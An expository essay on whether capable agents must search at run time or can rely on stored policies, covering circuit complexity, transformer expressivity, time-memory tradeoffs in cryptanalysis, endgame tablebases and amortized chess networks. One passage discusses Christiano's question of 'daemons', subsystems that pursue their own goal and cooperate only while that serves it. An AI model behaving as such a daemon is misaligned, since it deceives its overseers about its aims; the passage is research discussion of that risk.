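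A rule with two tables, taking up less storage than a typical photo, could supply every answer the observer's procedure needs. It doesn't predict anything or compare plans when it acts. The probabilities are still there in a sense, because the 100,000 bits jointly determine them, much as a printed tide table contains information about the moon's orbit. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

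The theorem shows that someone or something had to learn how the environment works. But that learning may have happened before the system received its first input, as with a perfect Nim table.

### Theorems from 2026

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For random agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two options by coin toss is always at least half as good as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two sequences joined by "or", are enough.

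The proof shows that, in a partly hidden environment, an agent can achieve these goals as well as possible by making the right first choice and then moving at random forever, since nothing penalizes it for taking a long time. Cifuentes says the agent only needs to understand the arithmetic that determines which option is more likely. It may even achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes suspects that a time penalty could make the result false.

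*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets closer to Wentworth's problem by drawing conclusions about an agent's memory. It also requires competence only on average, not at every goal. The proofs treat each test as a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a 75 percent chance and the agent's regret is 0.05, the agent can bet on the wrong outcome at most 7.5 percent of the time. Suppose two histories look the same at this moment but call for opposite bets. An agent that stored both in the same way would have to bet the same way after each and would lose too often, so its memory must distinguish them.

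This constrains internal structure, though only for differences that the tests measure. Nayebi also derives a kind of modularity for tasks that divide into separate blocks. But a table can satisfy the memory requirement with one row for each group of histories that call for the same bets. The agent's memory then only has to record which row it is on. Nayebi draws conclusions about what an agent must predict and remember, but does not conclude that it generates and compares plans.

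None of these theorems limits the agent's size or running time, so none could exclude a table. A size limit would exclude the largest tables, but Chapman's program would still pass easily. To infer search from good behavior, one would also have to assume or prove that no compact rule can do the task, and that depends on how much a small circuit can compute.

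## How much problem-solving a circuit of fixed size can hold

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Signals pass from the inputs to the output and never loop back. A trained network amounts to a very large circuit, because a forward pass does the same arithmetic in the same order whatever the input. A proof that a task needs a huge circuit would also prove that no small table, direct rule or short search can do it. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware problems require, have known since 1949 that almost every task needs a huge circuit, but they have had little success proving this about any particular task.

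### Why running time isn't enough

Theorists compare methods by how fast the resources each method needs grow with the length of the input, n. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, they usually call a method efficient if its resource use stays below some polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would be faster in practice than one taking n^10000, but the rule has matched experience often enough for theorists to rely on it.

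If only running time counted, a lookup table would be efficient at everything. A program can find the entry for a 100-bit input by following 100 branches, one per bit. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, write that such a program "would feel like cheating", because the real computation is already in its code and only routing is left for run time. A measure of efficiency therefore has to include the program's size as well as its running time.

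Aaronson uses the lookup table to make the old argument about whether machines could converse more precise. A finite table could pass any test of fixed length, so someone who thinks computers can't pass must mean that no efficient program can. That is a claim about how the required resources grow as the conversation gets longer.

### A new circuit for every length

An ordinary program, such as one that applies Bouton's XOR rule, is uniform, meaning that the same text handles inputs of every length. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. In a nonuniform family, the circuit for 101 bits may have nothing in common with the one for 100, and no single program has to be able to produce every circuit in the family.

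Theorists often describe the freedom to use a different circuit for each input length as advice, an extra string that an ordinary program receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's length. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Circuits of polynomial size can solve exactly the same problems. The advice can describe the right circuit, which the program then simulates. Conversely, an engineer can turn the program's steps into gates and hardwire the advice.

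Nonuniform circuit families can solve some problems that no program can. If we number all computer programs, we can let every input of length n stand for the question of whether program n ever stops running. Turing proved that no program can answer this for every n, but a nonuniform family can, because each length has only one answer, which the circuit for that length can output as a constant. No program can compute these constants for every n, but the definition of P/poly only requires that polynomial-size circuits exist.

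A network's weights resemble advice in complexity theory, because the same weights serve every input and, in theory, any amount of computation could have gone into choosing them. If no circuit of a given size can do a task, no amount of training will let a network of that size do it in one pass. If such a circuit does exist, training may still never find the weights for it, because training can use only a limited amount of computation.

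### Counting circuits

Shannon derived the basic limit in *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) by comparing the number of tasks with the number of small circuits. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no tasks on n bits, the same as the number of plans for a robot with n sensors that must act or wait. For ten bits, that is about 10^308.

A circuit with g gates takes few bits to describe. Each gate needs four bits for its type and about log2(g) bits for each of its two connections, if there are many more gates than inputs. That was essentially Ginsberg's count for robot plans. But it lists each circuit many times over, because numbering the same gates in a different order changes nothing. Correcting for this saves nearly log2(g) bits per gate, which leaves about

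```
g × (log2(g) + 5.4)  bits
```

For circuits of g gates to cover every task on n inputs, the number of bits needed to describe one must reach 2^n, so g must be roughly 2^n/n. Nearly all tasks need about that many gates, because there are too few much smaller circuits to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. With 20 inputs, that is about 50,000 gates, compared with 30,000 by Ginsberg's count.

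A circuit of about 2^n/n gates is hardly better than a table, because each gate takes about n bits to describe. Writing down the whole circuit therefore takes about 2^n bits, as many as listing every answer. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that circuits only slightly larger than 2^n/n gates are enough for any task. A typical task therefore has no pattern for a circuit to use, and a circuit can do little better than store the answers.

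The same counting argument applies to a neural network of any design. A network with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each can hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^15 three-token strings, so storing an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each string takes 10^15 bits, more than 60 times what the weights can hold.

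Even the best possible setting of the network's weights would match only about 57 percent of a typical random list of 10^15 answers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But there are only 10^10 two-token strings, and one-bit answers to all of them would fit in less than a thousandth of the weights.

Chapman's objection to Ginsberg applies here too, because the questions people care about don't have arbitrary answers. Whether three tokens are all different is also a yes-or-no question about 10^15 strings, but three comparisons are enough to answer it. To conclude that a network must be doing something other than following a compact rule, someone would have to show that the task is one of the hard ones.

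### What advice can buy

Some of the best algorithms make random choices and occasionally give wrong answers. In 1978 Leonard Adleman proved that a small amount of stored work can eliminate these errors, because one fixed set of choices works for every input of a given length.

Testing for prime numbers is a good example. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random number, called a base, and uses it to look for evidence that the input is composite. It never accuses a prime, but it misses a composite at most a quarter of the time. Repeating it with 51 random bases cuts the chance of missing any particular composite to 4^-51, or 2^-102. There are at most 2^100 inputs of 100 bits, so the average number of composites that a random list of 51 bases misses is at most

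```
2^100 × 2^-102  =  1/4
```

Every list misses a whole number of composites, so if the average is below one, some list misses none. Someone who stored that list could test every 100-bit number without randomness or error, and the list would take about 5,100 bits instead of the 2^100 bits in a lookup table. Adleman's argument works for any polynomial-time randomized algorithm, once the algorithm is repeated enough times to make its errors rare.

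Programmers use the idea in practice. Jim Sinclair found seven bases that make the test exact for every number below 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 of them. This is an especially useful form of precomputation because the bases make a short calculation reliable for all of these numbers without storing the answer for any of them. Finding such a list can be much harder than using it, and the proof that a perfect list exists doesn't show how to recognize one.

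### What advice probably can't buy

A more ambitious hope is that work done in advance could replace search altogether. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, such as filling in a Sudoku grid or finding values that make a long logical formula true. The obvious way to solve them is to try candidates until one works. If every NP problem were in P/poly, then for each problem and input length, a circuit of reasonable size could find the answer without trying every candidate, and the hard work of finding that circuit could be done in advance.

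In *Some Connections between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes* (1980), Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a strong reason to doubt that NP problems have small circuits. An NP problem resembles a puzzle in which a single player asks whether any move wins. With an opponent, the player faces the harder question of whether any move wins against every reply. Adding more turns produces a series of questions called the polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists believe that each level is harder than the one below. Karp and Lipton showed that if NP problems had small circuits, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

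The proof starts with a two-move game in which the opponent goes first:

1. The question is whether, for every opening by the opponent, the player has a winning reply.
2. Once the opening is known, finding a reply is an NP problem. By assumption, a small circuit can decide whether a winning reply exists.
3. The same circuit can also construct the reply, one bit at a time. It first checks whether some winning reply begins with 0, and if none does, the first bit is 1. A reply of 100 bits takes about 100 such checks, compared with 2^100 candidates.
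4. One circuit handles every opening of that length. So the original question is equivalent to a new one: is there a small circuit whose reply wins against every opening?

A bad circuit can't cause a wrong "yes", since we can use the rules of the game to check whether its reply wins. The question has changed from "for every opening there is a reply" to "there is a circuit that works for every opening". Repeatedly swapping the order this way shortens any game with more turns to two turns.

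The circuit in step 4 is a stored policy. The theorem means that anyone who thinks a compact policy could replace all NP search must also accept a much more surprising claim about games. It doesn't prove that no such policy exists, and it would no longer be evidence against one if the ladder turned out to collapse for some other reason.

### Stored plans and stored policies

The finding that universal plans can't always be both small and fast rests on the same reasoning. Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström had already proved a version of it in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), where "small" means polynomial size and "fast" means polynomial time. Their result holds even under the weakest of three standards for reaching the goal, assuming the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

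Suppose the starting position in a planning problem spells out a logical formula, and the robot can reach the goal only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A universal plan for this problem has to react correctly to every formula of a given length. The plan is then advice that solves an NP problem, so Karp and Lipton's theorem applies. The problem becomes trivial if the plan has no limit on size, because it can then be a table, or no limit on time, because it can then be a short program that searches from scratch before every action.

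Eric Allender, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved a stronger result in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002). They studied Markov decision processes, environments where actions lead to new states with fixed probabilities and earn rewards. Some of these have a huge number of states but a short description, because each feature of the next state depends on only a few features of the current one. Allender and colleagues constructed a family of environments that can be described briefly even though the best way to behave in them cannot. For infinitely many sizes, no circuit of polynomial size computes an optimal policy, or even one that earns more than a tiny fraction of the best possible reward.

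Their environments work like the exchange between Victoria and Peter, the verifier and prover in Shieber's account of interactive proofs. The agent receives random questions from the environment and earns a reward by answering convincingly. Such exchanges can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. If a small circuit could replace the prover, combining it with the verifier would give a small randomized circuit for those problems. By Adleman's theorem, there would then be a small deterministic circuit for them too. So the result holds as long as PSPACE isn't contained in P/poly, which is a safer assumption than Jonsson and Bäckström's.

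Both results allow unlimited computation beforehand, so they limit what any stored policy can achieve. But they don't show that search is better than rules, because a search that finishes in polynomial time can also be written as a circuit of polynomial size. A quick search therefore fails in these environments too. An agent that did well at every size would have to be enormous or spend a very long time on some of its decisions. It could spend that time on a long search, but the theorems don't establish whether there are other ways to use it.

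### What the proofs of 2026 settled

All of this rests on assumptions because nobody has proved that any NP problem needs more than polynomial-size circuits. In November 2026, AI models proved the best-known algebraic version of that claim, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that Anthropic posted a proof just before Thanksgiving and OpenAI posted another a few hours later, both checked with the software Lean.

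The conjecture concerns two quantities that look almost identical. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, they are

```
determinant:  ad − bc
permanent:    ad + bc
```

The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n matrix both combine the same n! products, each made by taking one entry from every row and every column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs cause so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent, and the best known methods take about 2^n steps.

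Valiant asked the question for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers or other quantities instead of combining bits. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that VP contains the families of polynomials that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute, provided that the number of variables and the degree also grow only polynomially. VNP contains exponentially large sums of such polynomials. VP includes the determinant. The permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP, so VP and VNP are equal only if the permanent has small circuits.

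Anthropic's model proved that circuits for the permanent must have size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor. OpenAI's proof gives the slightly weaker exponent 5/4, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). For over forty years, the best lower bound for the permanent had been on the order of n² log n, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new bounds fail in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. VP and VNP are still separate in that arithmetic, but the proof has to use a different polynomial.

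The new bound, n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)), grows faster than every polynomial, but only slightly, because its exponent grows very slowly. If the constant c were 1, the bound would be about n^2.2 for a matrix with a thousand rows and n^2.7 for one with a million. These exponents are not far above 2, the exponent for the n² steps it takes to read the entries.

Valiant's conjecture applies to precomputation because his circuit families are nonuniform. The circuits may contain any constants, and the definition doesn't restrict how they are found. If the conjecture is true, no amount of precomputation stored in a polynomial number of gates will let a machine compute the permanents of all large matrices using only addition and multiplication.

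A Boolean circuit works on bits, so unlike an arithmetic circuit, it can read the individual digits of a number, test whether an entry is zero, and do something different in each case. Fortnow says the closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that no polynomial-size circuit with a depth of about (log n)² can count the solutions to every NP problem. The new proofs don't establish even this, which is weaker than showing that NP lies outside P/poly. As evidence that the algebraic setting may be easier, Fortnow points out that a quick randomized test can tell whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero. The matching question for Boolean circuits, whether some input produces a 1, is NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would solve every NP problem quickly.

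The method of proof is encouraging, however. Both proofs end with diagonalization, which constructs a function that every small circuit gets wrong on at least one input. Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier, which rules out many attempts to turn Shannon's counting argument into a bound for a specific problem.

Theorists disagree about how close anyone is to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Fortnow wrote that it "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent, and the next day he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof was "not far".

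The second post responded to two more arithmetic lower bounds from OpenAI. One shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps. A method that fast had appeared only in October, and *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, says that a proof of its optimality "never occurred to me". The other shows that the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N values into frequencies, takes about N × (log N)^(1/2) steps when each step combines earlier values linearly.

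The matrix paper also contained a bound for ordinary Boolean circuits that OpenAI hadn't pointed out. It applies to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different, like the three tokens above. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the paper proves that circuits for a list of n items must grow faster than n, by a factor of some power of log n. All earlier bounds for problems of this kind had been linear. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a related kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a Lean proof of the step from that network to Boolean circuits.

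By Shannon's argument, nearly all tasks with 1,000 input bits need around 10^298 gates. For a specific problem that people care about, the strongest general lower bound is only a constant number of gates per input bit. Nobody can yet show that a small circuit can't do a task such as proving theorems or planning a trip.

### What one forward pass can do

A transformer's forward pass is more restricted than circuits in general, because its depth is fixed. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves this for transformers whose internal numbers have about log n bits of precision on an input of n tokens: circuits in a class called TC0 can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have polynomial size and a constant number of layers. Each gate can take any number of inputs and test whether at least a given number of them are 1.

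TC0 circuits can add, multiply and sort. They can also tell whether a column of digits contains an odd number of 1s, so they can apply Bouton's rule for Nim. Because they can carry out the one-move search of Shannon's Nim machine as well, the limit on depth doesn't separate rules from shallow searches.

TC0 appears to exclude long chains of dependent steps. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that working out the order of a five-card deck after a long series of shuffles is as hard as any problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, so most theorists think it lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that no such transformer can read the description of an arbitrary logic circuit and work out its output in one pass, unless logarithmic memory is enough to solve every polynomial-time problem.

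Chain of thought removes the limit by letting the model write down intermediate results. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a logarithmic number of written steps adds only a little. A linear number of steps in the input length is enough to track the shuffled deck, consistent with He and colleagues' results for small transformers that wrote down each running result. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time.

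*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer with T written steps can imitate any circuit with T gates. The stored parameters describe the precomputed circuit, and at each step the model reads two earlier values, computes one gate and writes the result. If the parameters may differ for each input length, polynomial-length chains can solve every problem in P/poly, the class of problems solvable by nonuniform circuits of polynomial size.

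In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can follow the shuffles, and tell whether a path connects two points in a network, if their number of layers grows with log n. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also from 2025, they added blank tokens to the input, which let a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. With polynomially many blanks, fixed-depth transformers can do exactly what uniform TC0 circuits can. So blank tokens could hold many candidates side by side, while written steps let each stage of a search depend on the last.

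### From growing families to a single network

Apart from Shannon's count, most of these theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer without limit. A trained network is one finite circuit that handles only inputs of limited length, and a bound that holds for large enough n may not apply at those lengths.

A recent algorithm shows how wide this gap can be. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, in which the task is to find values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method takes at least 2^(cn) time, where n is the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, describes a method that is faster than 2^(cn) for every such c once n is large enough. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated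 that even the faster version of this method tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large, so in practice the algorithm would always be an exhaustive search.

The theorems about NP and P/poly also concern the worst case. A circuit that fails on one formula in a billion doesn't solve the problem in the theorists' sense, though most users would be satisfied with it. Allender and colleagues' result is more robust because it also excludes policies that are only roughly as good as the best. But they built their environments to be hard, and it is an open question how often ordinary tasks resemble them.

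A small circuit may also exist even if nobody can find it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with applying this point to the Turing test: an efficient program that passes might exist but take exponential resources to find. In encryption, for example, someone who scrambles messages with a secret 128-bit key is using a small circuit with the key wired in. An outsider who sees millions of messages alongside their scrambled versions has plenty of training data for that circuit, but if the cipher is good, nobody knows a way to recover the circuit that is much better than trying 2^128 keys. So when a network fails to learn a direct rule, the rule may still be small.

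A small circuit can perform a search. A circuit for a puzzle with 20 yes-or-no choices could contain 2^20 copies of the part that checks a solution, one for each combination, and a final stage that picks a combination that passed. This circuit searches even though it has a fixed number of layers. Showing that a network is equivalent to a small circuit therefore doesn't show that the network merely retrieves answers or follows a rule.

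The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related problem in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). A "daemon" here is a part of a system that pursues its own goal and does the assigned task only because doing so currently serves that goal. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task never contains one. A daemon has to work out that cooperating is worthwhile before it does anything useful, and a circuit that skipped this reasoning should be smaller.

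The argument is plausible but informal, and it applies only to the reasoning about whether to cooperate, which a smaller circuit could drop. If comparing candidates is the way to do the task with the fewest gates, the smallest circuit would still compare them. In Nim it wouldn't, because XORing the pile sizes takes fewer gates than looking ahead. For a puzzle without such a shortcut, the smallest circuit might well perform a search.

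## How much run-time search stored work can replace

For most tasks, nobody knows how small a circuit can be, but people have proved or measured how much run-time work a given amount of stored work saves for a few of them. Breaking a cipher is the clearest case because a good cipher has no pattern for a direct rule to use, so the only options are storage and search.

### Chains of keys

Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and an attacker has the encrypted version of a known message, such as eight blank spaces, but not the key. The attacker can try keys until one gives the same result, which takes up to N steps and almost no memory. Or they can encrypt the eight blanks under every key beforehand and store all N results, after which finding any key takes about one step. Hellman's *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980) describes methods that use less memory than the full table and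 less run-time search than trying every key.

Hellman's example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys, so N is 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16. Let f be the function that encrypts the eight blanks under a key and trims the result to 56 bits. The output is as long as a key, so the attacker can feed it back into f and build a chain of keys:

1. Before the attack, pick m starting keys at random and apply f to each of them t times, which gives m chains.
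2. Store the first and last key of each chain, sorted by the last, and throw away everything between them.
3. During the attack, trim the intercepted text to 56 bits and compare it with the stored last keys. If none matches, apply f and compare again, up to t times.
4. When one matches, go back to the start of that chain and apply f until the intercepted value appears. The key just before it is probably the right one, and a quick test will confirm it.

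Each stored pair stands for t keys, so it is tempting to make the chains very long. The trouble is that f sometimes sends two keys to the same value. Two chains that meet in this way stay together from then on, and the table holds the same keys twice. A table holds about mt keys, and a new chain has t chances to run into one of them, so merging becomes common once mt² reaches N. Hellman calculated that about 80 percent of the keys are still distinct at that point. But such a table covers only about one key in t, so the attacker makes t tables and trims the encrypted text differently in each, which keeps chains in different tables from merging. In total, leaving out constant factors:

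```
storage:      M = m × t
run time:     T = t × t
preparation:  m × t × t = N

so  T × M² = (m × t × t)² = N²
```

Doubling the storage therefore cuts the run time to a quarter. If m and t are both N^(1/3), then storage and run time are both N^(2/3), which is about 170 billion for DES. As a check, Hellman reduced DES to 10-bit keys and made 20 tables of ten chains each, which covered 81.3 percent of the 1,024 keys.

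The preparation still requires about N evaluations of f, as many as one exhaustive search, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many keys to find. Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine could do the preparation in about a year and then find 100 keys a day, at roughly $10 each. Exhaustive search would have cost about $5,000 per key. After the preparation, the machine still searches through possible places in possible tables and tests the keys it finds there, but this search is about 70,000 times shorter than trying every key.

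The rate is better for a permutation, a function that never sends two inputs to the same output, because its chains can't merge. If f runs through all N keys in a single loop, the attacker stores a marker every √N steps. Given a value, they walk forward to the next marker, jump back to the previous marker, and walk forward again until they reach the key that leads to the value. With 2^56 keys, this takes about 270 million markers and about as many steps. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (2014) explains how to extend this method to permutations with several loops, so that M × T is about N.

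Yao (1990) proved in *Coherent functions and program checkers* that no method can do much better on permutations, however long its preparation, if it can learn about a permutation only by evaluating it. The bound does not apply to an attacker who finds a flaw in the cipher's design.

For functions whose chains can merge, the best possible rate is still unknown. Hellman's rate remains the best known for a random function. *Function Inversion Reporting* (2026) describes how Amos Fiat and Moni Naor extended his method to arbitrary functions, at a worse rate when many inputs share an output. Yao's bound also applies to these functions, but it allows a far better rate than anyone has found. At a run time of N^(2/3), the bound requires only about N^(1/3) storage, while Hellman's method uses N^(2/3). In *The Function-Inversion Problem* (2019), Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan asked whether Hellman's method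 is the best possible. According to *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (2026), they also showed that any improvement on Yao's bound would give new lower bounds for a type of circuit. Circuit bounds are notoriously hard to prove, which may be why nobody has improved on Yao's bound since 1990.

### Predicting what comes after a hash

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators*, uses a similar function to make a point about language models. A hash function turns any text into a short string. Computing the string is easy, but recovering the text from it is very hard. A web page might list hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The person who made the page started with the texts, but a model that predicts the page from left to right gets each hash first and has to recover the text. So predicting a page can be much harder than writing it, and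 training on human text doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability.

A network can memorize pairs that appear on many pages, such as common passwords and their hashes. Attackers also use stored work to crack passwords, in the form of "rainbow tables", a 2003 refinement of Hellman's chains. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan describe these tables as widely used.

Suppose instead that the text is fresh and consists of twelve random lowercase letters. There are 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16, such texts, slightly more than the number of DES keys. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If the hash behaves like a random function, Yao's bound implies that this network needs roughly 6,000 hash computations for each prediction (ignoring logarithmic factors), no matter how its makers chose the weights.

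Known methods need far more than that, and many of the computations must happen one after another. At Hellman's balanced point, each chain is about 457,000 steps long. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it might fit only ten hashes in a row, possibly fewer. With ten-step chains, the tables need a tenth as many entries as a complete table, but that is still about 10^18 bits, tens of thousands of times what the weights can hold.

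If the text is 128 random bits, Yao's bound rises to about 2 × 10^25 hash computations, far more than a model could write out in a chain of thought. Accepting a lower success rate doesn't help much, because the bound falls only in proportion to that rate. Succeeding one time in a million would still take about 2 × 10^19 computations.

So the training objective rewards an ability that no realistic network can acquire. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected more generally that there is no reason to expect networks of realistic size to become such good predictors. Yudkowsky replied that the post only addresses the claim that imitating humans can't make a model smarter than humans. That reply is fair, but the hash example can't show that training will produce run-time search. A real network will guess when it sees a new hash, and because such pages are rare, guessing adds very little to its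 training loss. If the page lists each text before its hash, the difficulty disappears, because the hash can be computed from the text by a direct rule.

### Endgame tablebases

Although chess has plenty of structure, programmers have built complete tables for positions with only a few pieces. These endgame tablebases record the result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings. The program that builds a tablebase works backward from checkmates, which it marks as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost one, and as lost if every move leads to a won one, and repeats this until nothing changes. Any position still unmarked is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first.

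Chess has about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces, according to *Op1*, a February 2026 article by the free chess site Lichess. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free set of tablebases to cover them all, the work of Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. The set takes up about 17 TiB, or roughly a third of a bit per position. It compresses this well because similar positions often have the same result.

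Adding an eighth piece to a chess tablebase multiplies the number of positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10^16. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Kirill Kryukov calculated that the largest single combination of eight pieces has 87 trillion positions. In the same thread, de Man, writing as syzygy, estimated that generating the largest eight-piece tables without pawns would take a computer with at least 37.2 terabytes of shared memory. Lichess says that a full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon".

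In 2026, Lichess published a partial set of eight-piece chess endgame tables, covering positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless something is captured first, so the builders could skip most of the other eight-piece tables. The set takes up 63 TiB and contains only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions, but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that come up in real games.

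Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 positions, and the computer scientist John Tromp later put the number at about 4.8 × 10^44. By Tromp's estimate, the seven-piece tables cover about one legal position in 10^30.

For the positions they cover, chess endgame tables replace nearly all of the search a program would otherwise do. For each position, they store the result and the distance to the next milestone, such as a capture, but not the best move. A program must therefore still search one move ahead, as Shannon's Nim machine does, looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the move that leads to the best one. A table that stored the best move for each position would make this search unnecessary.

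Perfect stored answers may also add very little to a program that searches well. A member of the same forum reported in *Tablebase suggestion* on 50,000 fast games between two copies of the chess engine Stockfish, one of which had the six-piece tables. That copy came out 1.3 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error of 1.5. (Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent, and one rated 400 points higher about 91 percent.)

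### Training in place of search in Hex

Networks can apply stored work to positions that nobody has examined. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much run-time search this replaces in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, in which the network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns from the improved choices. The largest networks had eight layers of 1,024 neurons, or about eight million weights, while a 9-by-9 board has up to 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, arrangements of stones. Each search examined 64 positions during training. Afterward, Jones varied the number of positions from 1 to 512 and compared the playing strength of networks saved at different stages of training.

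On the 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let agents play equally well with about a fifteenth of the run-time compute. At that rate, an agent needs about 200 times as much training compute to play equally well with a 500th of the run-time compute. This held down to a search of a single position, where the move comes directly from the network's output.

Jones had expected run-time search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search at run time has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues use the same reasoning in their toy model. If every Hex position needed a completely different policy, as in that model, training would have to be divided among an astronomical number of positions and could replace hardly any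 search. The measured rate suggests that Hex positions have a lot in common.

The figure may not hold for other tasks. The board was small enough for an existing program, MoHex, to play perfectly, and one of Jones's agents could reach nearly perfect play after about three hours of training on a single graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that doesn't measure how much search the training replaces.

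### Chess from a network alone

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to put a chess engine's search into a network's weights. The researchers extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games between people on Lichess, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

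The program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It got every move right in 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations.

Memorized positions can't account for this. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, compared with 14.7 percent of positions from ordinary games, mostly from the opening moves. The network is also too small to be a table of its own training data. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the estimates into 128 levels, so each estimate takes 7 bits and the full set takes about 107 billion. Even at 32 bits per weight, the network holds fewer than 9 billion bits. The estimates would compress to some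 extent, but a network that only stored them could not evaluate a new position.

The program had some help, though. When several moves all looked certain to win, it tended to switch among them without finishing the game. In games on Lichess, if the program and Stockfish both scored the program's five best moves above 99 percent, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. Ruoss and colleagues also added a rule to avoid draws by repetition, because the network's input didn't include earlier positions in the game.

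The 2895 rating is hard to interpret as well. The same program was rated only 2299 against other programs, and *CHSM8* (2026) later put it at 2505 in games against Stockfish. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for networks like this, since the evidence from games with people is almost all from online blitz. Comparisons within one group of players are safer:

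| Network | Plays its top suggestion | Compares all legal moves | Uses tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (2024 version) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
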